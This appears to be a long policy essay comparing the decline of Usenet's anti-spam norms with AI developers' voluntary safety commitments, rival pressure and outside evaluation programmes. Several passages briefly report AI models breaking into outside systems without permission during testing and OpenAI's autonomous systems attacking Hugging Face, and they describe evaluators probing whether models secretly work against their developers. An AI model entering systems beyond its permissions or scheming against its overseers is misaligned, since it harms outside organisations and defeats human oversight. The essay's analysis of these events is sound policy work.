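On Usenet, a person who had bought an account that morning could post to every unmoderated newsgroup his provider carried, just like someone who had been there since 1980. Newcomers did not have to earn this access, so users avoided the drawbacks of distrusting them but had no protection when some turned out to be hostile.

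Internet peering shows that a large number of participants does not by itself make an informal rule fail. Thousands of networks take part, and nearly all their agreements are unwritten. Leeson's *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange* offers a possible reason. It argues, using the example of trade between groups in precolonial Africa, that large and varied groups can trade honestly if outsiders first send signals that bring them socially closer. Network operators do something similar when they register a network number, attend conferences and become known to other engineers.

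### Did the rule need official backing?

On ARPANET, informal sanctions probably depended on formal authority. Users' complaints started the DEC case, but the company answered to a government agency that could cut it off. Frank Ellis ignored everyone until an official threatened him.

The evidence is weaker elsewhere. The government's rules never covered posts sent between Usenet sites by telephone, yet users restrained themselves there too. Thomas's employer punished him without the government's help, after the National Science Foundation had loosened its rules. No official backed the volunteers who penalised UUNET, and most peering has no regulator either.

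In these cases someone else could impose a serious loss. Thomas faced that threat from his university, and UUNET faced it from a group of volunteers who could make its customers unhappy. Government backing was one of several sources of such power, and its end did the most damage where nothing replaced it, as with the self-employed customer of a small provider.

### Did sending become too cheap?

Low cost made the lawyers' advertisement attractive, and it was also why DEC chose email in 1978. Throughout this period, once a site had paid for its connection, an extra message cost its sender almost nothing.

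The mismatch between what senders paid and what they used was therefore old. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a summary of Ostrom's conditions, includes a rule that what users take should be related to the labour, materials or money they put in. Usenet broke this rule from the start because the receiving sites bore most of the cost, yet restraint held for more than a decade.

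The return on a message increased. DEC could reach a few hundred people, most of them in the computer business, while the lawyers could use a program to post to people in many countries and walks of life. In the condition, G rose because the audience grew, while the cost of sending was already close to zero.

Network operators could hijack one another's addresses just as cheaply, but most do not, because they would risk losing their connections.

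### Did competing providers stop caring?

A provider that depends on subscriptions has a reason to keep customers who pay, including unpleasant ones. AGIS knowingly served the largest bulk mailer at the time, and UUNET was slow to act on complaints until the volunteers penalised it.

The lawyers' providers behaved better than this explanation suggests. Internet Direct closed their account by the next morning, and Netcom publicly turned them away. Competition mattered because there were so many other providers to try. When one company refused them, however promptly, they only had to sign up with another.

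Competition could also help the volunteers. The Usenet Death Penalty worked against large providers because their customers could leave. A provider was itself a member of Usenet and had a lot to lose, even when its individual customers had very little. The volunteers watched the providers and forced them to watch their customers, which in effect recreated the two levels of the diamond trade.

### Why exclusion lost its force

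The cases differ most clearly in what exclusion would have cost.

| Case | What the offender stood to lose | What happened | Explanations it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEC, 1978 | Access to a network that many of its customers used | It stopped after one warning | Profit, cheap sending |
| Clarence Thomas, January 1994 | His job, and his university's connection | The university suspended him and apologised | Profit, lapse of official backing, anonymity |
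| Canter and Siegel, April 1994 | A $30 account that they could replace | They posted again in June | Anonymity |
| UUNET and CompuServe, 1997 | Customers who wanted Usenet | They changed their rules within days | Profit, lapse of official backing, competition |
| Peering | The connections that a network sells | Most networks keep the rules without contracts | Numbers, cheap sending, lapse of official backing, competition |

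The two cases from 1994 make the best comparison because they happened only twelve weeks apart. The network was about the same size, sending cost as little, the official rules were much the same, and both senders posted separate copies to more than a thousand newsgroups. Unlike the lawyers, Thomas had an employer whom strangers could contact. But their motives also differed. Thomas wanted to warn people about the end of the world and may never have intended to post again, whereas the lawyers were building a business. A commercial advertiser with a university job would be a cleaner test, but no well-documented case from that year is known.

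Replaceable accounts cannot be the whole cause, because they existed several years before the collapse. The World was selling accounts to the public by about 1990, and a few people had run Usenet sites from home since at least 1987, but nobody drew comparable attention with them. By 1994 the audience had grown enough to make a mass advertisement worthwhile, and enough people had joined who had no attachment to the old customs. The lawyers' advertisement is best explained by this combination of a larger G and a much smaller V.

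Others then learned from the publicity that the punishment was bearable. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, describe models of large groups in which one breach leads other members to stop cooperating too. The effect on Usenet was milder, since most users kept posting as before and the new spam came largely from people who had never followed the custom.

All this rests on a handful of cases, most of which are known because they caused a scandal. Advertisers who considered posting but decided not to left no record.

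### Other readings of the story

Some scholars doubt that the explanation lies in enforcement. Finn Brunton, in *Spam: A Shadow History of the Internet* (2013), treats spam as the exploitation of places where people's attention has already gathered. He argues that online communities defined themselves partly by debating what counted as spam. He likens users' attacks on offenders to the charivari, a noisy procession that villagers used to humiliate neighbours who had broken local custom.

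The comparison fits the evidence. A charivari hurts someone who has to go on living in the village, but Canter and Siegel wrote in their book that the people online were not a community, only a large number of individuals, some of whom might buy something. Brunton's reading also considers whether the two sides agree on what they are members of, which G and V in the condition do not measure.

Bryan Pfaffenberger, who studied technology and society at the University of Virginia, disputed the idea that Usenet had ever been harmonious. In his 1996 article "If I Want It, It's OK", he argued that free speech on Usenet came out of years of conflict between the administrators who ran the machines and the users who wanted to post, and did not follow automatically from the technology. The quarrels over the Great Renaming and the alt groups support him, as does the volunteers' later refusal to judge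 content because they knew users would not accept it.

His account fits disputes about sex and drugs better than the dispute about mass posting. The administrators and activists who answered the December 1994 straw poll overwhelmingly approved of cancelling mass posts. Users argued over who should decide what others could read, but few defended posting the same text a thousand times.

Every Usenet server had an owner who could refuse any post, which is why blocking and the Usenet Death Penalty were possible. *UseNet and Democratization* (Ford, 2026) takes Usenet as the first and in some ways purest example of an open network, and describes it as running on "infrastructure no one owned". That description is true of the network as a whole, but not of the individual servers.

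### Did the old rule deserve to go?

Some people at the time thought the norm mainly protected existing users. Ludwig, a subscriber to the com-priv mailing list, passed on a standard introduction to Usenet without endorsing it and joked that it came from the "net.police" or "The Society of Old Guard Usenetters". The message also raised the question of whether the conduct under discussion broke "any rules to which the users agreed".

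The question was fair, because most people who joined in 1993 and 1994 had no part in making the customs, and Ostrom's list includes a say for the people the rules affect. The customs also suited some trades better than others. A computer company could announce a new product in a moderated group with technical readers, while an immigration lawyer had only a few suitable newsgroups. Posner and Rasmusen write that "norms, like laws, can be bad", so it is sometimes good that a norm is weak.

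The original reasons for banning advertisements had weakened too. Feinler's objection that advertising was unfair to companies outside ARPANET no longer applied once anyone could buy a connection. The government's worry about competing with private networks ended when those networks took over.

Kollock and Smith thought that members who know the group and intend to stay should help write its rules, but that rules tend to be poor when many of the people making them know little or have little at stake. Canter and Siegel were not asking for a vote on the rules in any case.

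More importantly, thousands of copies of a post were as much of a nuisance to newcomers as to veterans, so the objection to mass posting did not depend on who had arrived first. By 1994 the ban on advertising as such had become hard to defend, but the limit on copies was still defensible. Usenet's volunteers eventually made much the same distinction when they chose to count copies and ignore content.

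## Have AI developers kept their voluntary commitments?

AI developers have kept some of their voluntary commitments, mostly the ones that were easy to check or close to what they already did. For many of the rest, nobody outside the companies can tell whether they have been kept. These commitments are public promises that no law requires the companies to make. Most of the companies signed a written text, whereas the lawyers who advertised on Usenet had never agreed to its customs. But a signature restrains a company only if someone would notice a breach and the company would lose something by it.

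| Date | Promise | Companies | Main content | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | 7 at first, 16 in the end | Test models, protect them from theft, report on them | None |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 from several continents | Publish a policy on severe risks and follow it | The published policies |
| December 2024 | Chinese industry commitments | 17 Chinese companies | Set up safety teams, test models, protect data | The companies' own disclosures |
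| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | 6 US companies | Four layers of control over advanced models | Auditors the companies hire, and committees of their boards |
| 4 December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and others took part | Ten general principles | None |

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The promises fall into three groups:

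- **Safety before release.** Companies would test their models by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm, and share what they learned about dangers with governments and one another.
- **Security.** They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever holds them to run it. They would also reward outsiders who reported flaws.
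- **Public trust.** They would help people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound, report on what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. It therefore didn't apply to a company's next model if that model only matched or trailed the leading ones. In September the White House changed the threshold to the company's own most powerful model.

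The companies meant to keep these commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force. The next president revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments. Nobody set up a way to monitor them, either.

### How the companies scored

The most detailed check, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), came two years later. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording. For example, the commitment to research risks to society became four indicators: whether the company empowered its trust and safety teams, advanced safety research, advanced privacy and protected children.

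A company earned a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. The researchers used documents available by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports, so that each company controlled its own score. Two researchers separately judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the others by discussion.

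| Company | Signed | Member of the Frontier Model Forum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 67% each |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 50% each |
| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 47% |
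| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 43% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 40% |
| Adobe, Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 37% each |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 13% |

The average score was 53%. Apple's score is partly due to timing, because it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%. But half of the 16 made no models that produce pictures or sound, and they got full marks because the promise did not apply to them. Every company also earned a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. A company that made only text models therefore got five of the 30 points, about 17%, whatever else it did.

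The companies' lowest average score was for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The difference is due to Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed table and zero in the summary. Either way, at least ten companies had published nothing that earned a point. They may have had good security but not disclosed it, since describing defences can help an attacker.

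Companies averaged 34% on rewards for reporting flaws, and eight scored zero. Secrecy cannot excuse these scores, because a reward works only if outsiders know about it.

Vague wording made other scores hard to interpret. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting images of child abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even where a company's other conduct worked against it, but they were stricter about the companies' own claims. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws without stating that they covered AI, so it missed the point for including AI. Meta cited public documents as evidence that it shared information with governments and other companies. The researchers did not accept them, though Meta earned most of the information-sharing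 points on other evidence.

Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, so the scores measure what companies disclosed and may understate what they did. But a reporter for MIT Technology Review found similar results in 2024 by asking the first seven signatories what they had done. The six replies showed progress on red-teaming, marking AI-generated content and safety research, and less on sharing information and rewarding outsiders who report problems.

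### Do promises work, or do careful companies sign?

The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. The gap was wider between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety in advanced AI, and everyone else (74% against 41%).

These two findings are nearly the same, because the first seven signatories were the Forum's six members plus Inflection, which never joined. Only Inflection's score could therefore separate the effect of signing early from the effect of being a leading developer. Inflection scored 37%, below the average of the companies that signed later, which doesn't support the idea that signing early mattered. This is weak evidence, because Inflection is only one company and was unusual in that Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024.

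Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already suited the first signatories' business. That is plausible, because the promises describe things that developers of large general-purpose models do, and several of the later signatories mostly did not develop models. Forum membership also raised the score directly, because it was the usual way to earn the point for exchanging information about risks. But that is one indicator out of 30 and cannot explain a gap of 34 percentage points.

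The study could not show that the commitments worked, because it includes only companies that had signed and no scores from before July 2023. Its search for evidence also went back to the beginning of 2023, so the first signatories may have received some credit for things they did before signing.

The scores suggest that self-interest explains much of the companies' compliance. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the US government, through agreements that gave the AI Safety Institute access to their models.

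In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google and Microsoft would probably now earn that last point, nearly three years after their promise. But the government had to ask for access and sign agreements first, so this is weak evidence that the promise alone would have led them to give access.

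### The commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are better evidence that a promise can change conduct. The signatories included most of the leading US developers, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Each agreed to decide what level of severe risk from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or release any model whose risk it could not keep below that level. Each also agreed to publish its policy before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

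Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published such policies before they signed, so these careful companies were promising what they already did. But Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI first published theirs in February 2025, around the date of the French summit. That timing is hard to explain without the promise. Unlike a promise to "advance privacy", this one required a specific document by a set date, so anyone could check whether a company had published it.

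Each company set the limits in its own policy and decides for itself whether a model has reached them, so publishing the policy shows only that the company wrote it.

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models drew worldwide attention in January 2025, had not signed in Seoul. It did sign the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which a Chinese industry alliance published in December 2024, along with 16 other companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. The companies promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, disclose what their models could and could not do, and support safety research. These commitments are similar to the American ones of 2023 and about as general.

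Safety ratings allow a rough comparison between companies that signed different commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes grades from a panel of outside experts. In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, Zhipu and DeepSeek all received a D, and Alibaba a D−. Meta had signed both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments and DeepSeek had signed neither, yet they received the same grade. The grades cover safety in general, not whether companies kept particular promises, and the institute campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI. Even so, they suggest that signing commitments is a poor guide to a company's conduct.

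### The White House accord of September 2026

By the summer of 2026, governments had a new worry because AI models had broken into other organisations' computers while their developers were testing them. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

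On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI. The companies agreed that anyone training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and afterwards. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
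2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

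The industry drafted the accord itself. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) reports that the idea arose when Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it, but neither company signed. Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments.

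The accord had no penalties and, at first, no dates. Trump called it "morally binding". He told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

The dates came nine weeks later. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX now standing in for xAI, its AI division. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists what each company agreed to do:

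| Due by | What the company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Made public how and when it will build technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted basic in-house rules that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | If possible, convened independent directors to check whether it is keeping the accord |

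None of these dates had arrived by early December 2026, so no company had yet met or missed one. The first three will be easy to check, as the Seoul deadline was, if the companies announce what they have done. Other parts are looser. According to the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", but these had not yet been fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that relies on the American news site Semafor.

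Some coverage made the deadlines sound firmer than they are. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls them binding, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest promises are the least specific. In September 2026 King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland, and confidential talks followed. On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, published ten principles at a Buckingham Palace reception.

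Under the principles quoted in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and people should always control it because the "stakes are ultimate". The principles also include prudence in developing the most advanced systems and fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens.

It is not clear that any company has signed the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other firms who contributed to the text. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls several of these companies signatories and says it is unclear whether the principles bind them.

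The foundation said it wanted to offer values for judging future choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, saw this as a strength, saying the initiative "looks beyond regulation" to questions about the values people want to live by, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, also welcomed the principles, but said engineers still had to put them into practice by settling who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. Until somebody does that, it is hard to show that a company has broken them.

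### A first step, or a substitute for law?

Defenders of the 2026 accord present it as a beginning. Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both called it "a start", though they disagree about the danger of AI. Amodei had urged leading companies to slow down that month, while Zuckerberg had played down fears of runaway AI. Both still signed the same page within about a week of the first conversation, which is a fair argument for the voluntary route. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* records that Johnson told reporters agreement in Congress had been "elusive" and that technology had overtaken the House's earlier report on AI.

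Voluntary measures also let companies try different methods before a legislature chooses one, and let a global company follow the same practice in countries with different laws. The signatories accepted in the accord that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The record since 2023 weakens this last argument. The first White House commitments were also supposed to fill the time until regulation arrived, but in September 2026 Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was still deadlocked. David Sacks, an adviser to the president on AI, responded to the accord by saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read this as treating the job as done. Voluntary commitments can make regulation seem less urgent. Meanwhile, states and other countries have begun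 to write some of these commitments into law.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the approach. He argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm, because the public bears the costs of developers' unsafe decisions. The accord does leave those costs with the public, but it could still help, since outside audits could reveal problems that a regulator or a court later acts on.

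Whether AI developers will keep their commitments depends on the auditors, whom the companies choose and pay. No rule settles who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Another auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for the profession, because otherwise careless firms will undercut careful ones. People who sell audits stand to gain from stricter rules, and Desai's firm offers the kind of service she was writing about. Their point still holds, because a developer that wants a report with few criticisms has good reason to pick an undemanding auditor.

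Internal checks have a similar weakness. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed warnings from their own staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's fourth layer is a sensible response because it lets people who raise an alarm go past the executives to the board, but none of the layers extends beyond the board. In 2025, Wang and colleagues advised governments to make commitments precise, fit them to each kind of company and let the public verify them. The December deadlines made the accord more precise, but its four layers include no report to the public.

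The accord also does not bind companies that have not signed it. Its six signatories are all American, and Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and every Chinese developer remain outside it. The bulk mailers' council of 1997 had the same weakness, since its rules did not apply to senders who never joined.

A newcomer may not know what the other developers have agreed to. In August 2026 the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies and produced a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had not published the framework, and that smaller developers were unhappy about having to guess at rules their larger rivals had discussed.

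## Has pressure from rivals changed what AI developers do?

Pressure from rivals has changed what AI developers publish and promise, but there is much less evidence that it has changed how they build models or how fast they work. Such pressure means that other developers criticise a company, set an example for it or threaten to exclude it. AI developers have criticised and copied one another, but they did not threaten to exclude anyone in any of the episodes below, although exclusion worked best against the providers that spammers used. Journalists, campaigners and politicians were usually applying pressure at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much rivals contributed.

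### Two late safety reports

A model card, also called a system card, is a document in which a developer describes a model, the tests it ran and the dangers it found. By early 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic usually published one with each major model, and outsiders had come to expect every leading company to do the same.

On 25 March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. It had promised in the 2023 White House commitments to publish reports on significant new models. A Google manager told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. On 16 April, after three weeks of criticism, Google published a six-page card, which several policy researchers said had too little detail to be useful. It published a fuller version on 28 April. In August,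 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it had kept them.

Google had said it would publish the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the model became generally available, which happened in June 2025, but it published the card about two months earlier, in April. It probably did so because of criticism, though little of that came from rivals. They were in a weak position to complain, since OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card that month, saying it was not a frontier model. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published the card on the same day.

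Rivals played a larger part in the case of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released on 9 July 2025, also without a safety report. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". He conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems too, but said they at least tested their models before release and wrote up the results.

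xAI published a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. On the same day it issued the final version of its policy on severe risks, which it had promised for May. When it released Grok 4 Fast in September, it published the model card at the same time.

The order of events suggests that the criticism worked, but xAI had other reasons to publish. On 31 July it had signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI, two days before the first EU duties for general-purpose models took effect. In July it had also won a US defence contract worth up to $200 million. Both researchers posted as individuals, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic threatened xAI. Rivals' employees probably helped to make the missing document embarrassing when xAI needed officials to trust it. The effect did not extend beyond the document, since outside experts still gave xAI a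 D for safety that December.

### Policies that depend on rivals

Developers also watch one another when they write their own rules, and some have reserved the right to do less if a rival does less. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, gained such a clause in April 2025. It covers the case in which another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, meaning one that could make severe harm easier or open new ways of causing it, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, on four conditions:

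- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- Its own safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's, and it shares information to show this.

Google wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar escape clause for years, but also a promise to stop training a model if safeguards fell behind the model's abilities.

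Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves several of the stricter measures into the second group. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, so the promise would not apply if it believed it was level with its rivals or slightly behind.

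There is a serious case for these clauses. If a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere without safeguards, a company that holds back may lose customers while preventing little harm. It is also more honest for a company to publish its conditions than to make a promise it would quietly break.

One company's breach can release many others from their commitments. Suppose a new entrant sells a model that gives real help with biological weapons and has only weak filters. An established developer confirms this, reasons that people with bad intentions can already use the newcomer's model, and cuts its own safeguards to a little above the newcomer's. Four others with the same clause do likewise. If each adds 5% to the risk that the newcomer created, each can say that its own contribution is small, but together the five add 25%. OpenAI's clause requires it to keep stronger safeguards than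 the offender, but the least careful company still sets the reference point. If that company has published its model's weights, the breach is also permanent, because anyone can run a copy.

This is close to the contagion that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe, which Usenet mostly escaped. Network operators also avoid it, because they cut off a hijacker's connections rather than hijack addresses themselves. A rival-dependent clause reduces the newcomer's head start, because competitors can skip the same precautions. But it is a weak punishment, because it takes away nothing the newcomer already had, and the public bears most of the harm.

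Governments also face pressure from rivals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that democracies could slow AI development only as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, allowed.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) theorizes that competition can also spread precautions. In this "Race to the Top", one company shows that a precaution is practical and market forces push others to copy it. His main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice.

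This mechanism is plausible because researchers are scarce and many of them care about safety. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. But Amodei names no practice that spread this way, and he has an interest in believing that the mechanism works. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so rivals may get a false picture of what recruits value. He also objects that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic pulls others into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race to match its own safety standard, which he considers far too low.

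The best test of the theory so far began on Saturday 12 September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the sequence in US Eastern time:

| Time | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must pace the development of frontier models |
| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceX, which owns xAI | "Dario is right" |
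| 12.30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct, with details still to work out |

Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Three competitors endorsed a fourth within nine hours, and each was plainly responding to Amodei's essay, so his example seems to have influenced them.

The companies were also under pressure from outside the industry. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were asking for emergency legislation, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning of the danger to humanity. Over the summer, OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to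 avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, a critic of the slowdown, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that otherwise everyone would know the slowdown was an attempt to capture the regulators or an election stunt.

A company can agree that the industry should slow down without committing to a particular speed. The White House accord, which all four companies joined 17 days later, included controls and audits but did not limit the pace of development.

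### Did the outside evaluators get in?

Amodei also made a promise in his essay that outsiders could check. He said Anthropic would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, whether or not anyone else did. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

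Anthropic moved first. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. On 15 October it wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, the team had six people, with company equipment and workspace.

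Three weeks later the team published its first report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Rivalry gave Anthropic reasons both to show off its openness and to limit it. Anthropic kept its promise of access, but readers cannot check much of what METR learned from it.

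OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's promise. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four organisations:

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and later the monitoring of its models |
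| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

These are respected evaluators, and some of their access is deep, including unreleased versions of models and training data. But they face tighter limits than employees do. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to staff. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's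 internal Slack messages, where much of its daily discussion takes place.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. That right soon proved useful. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

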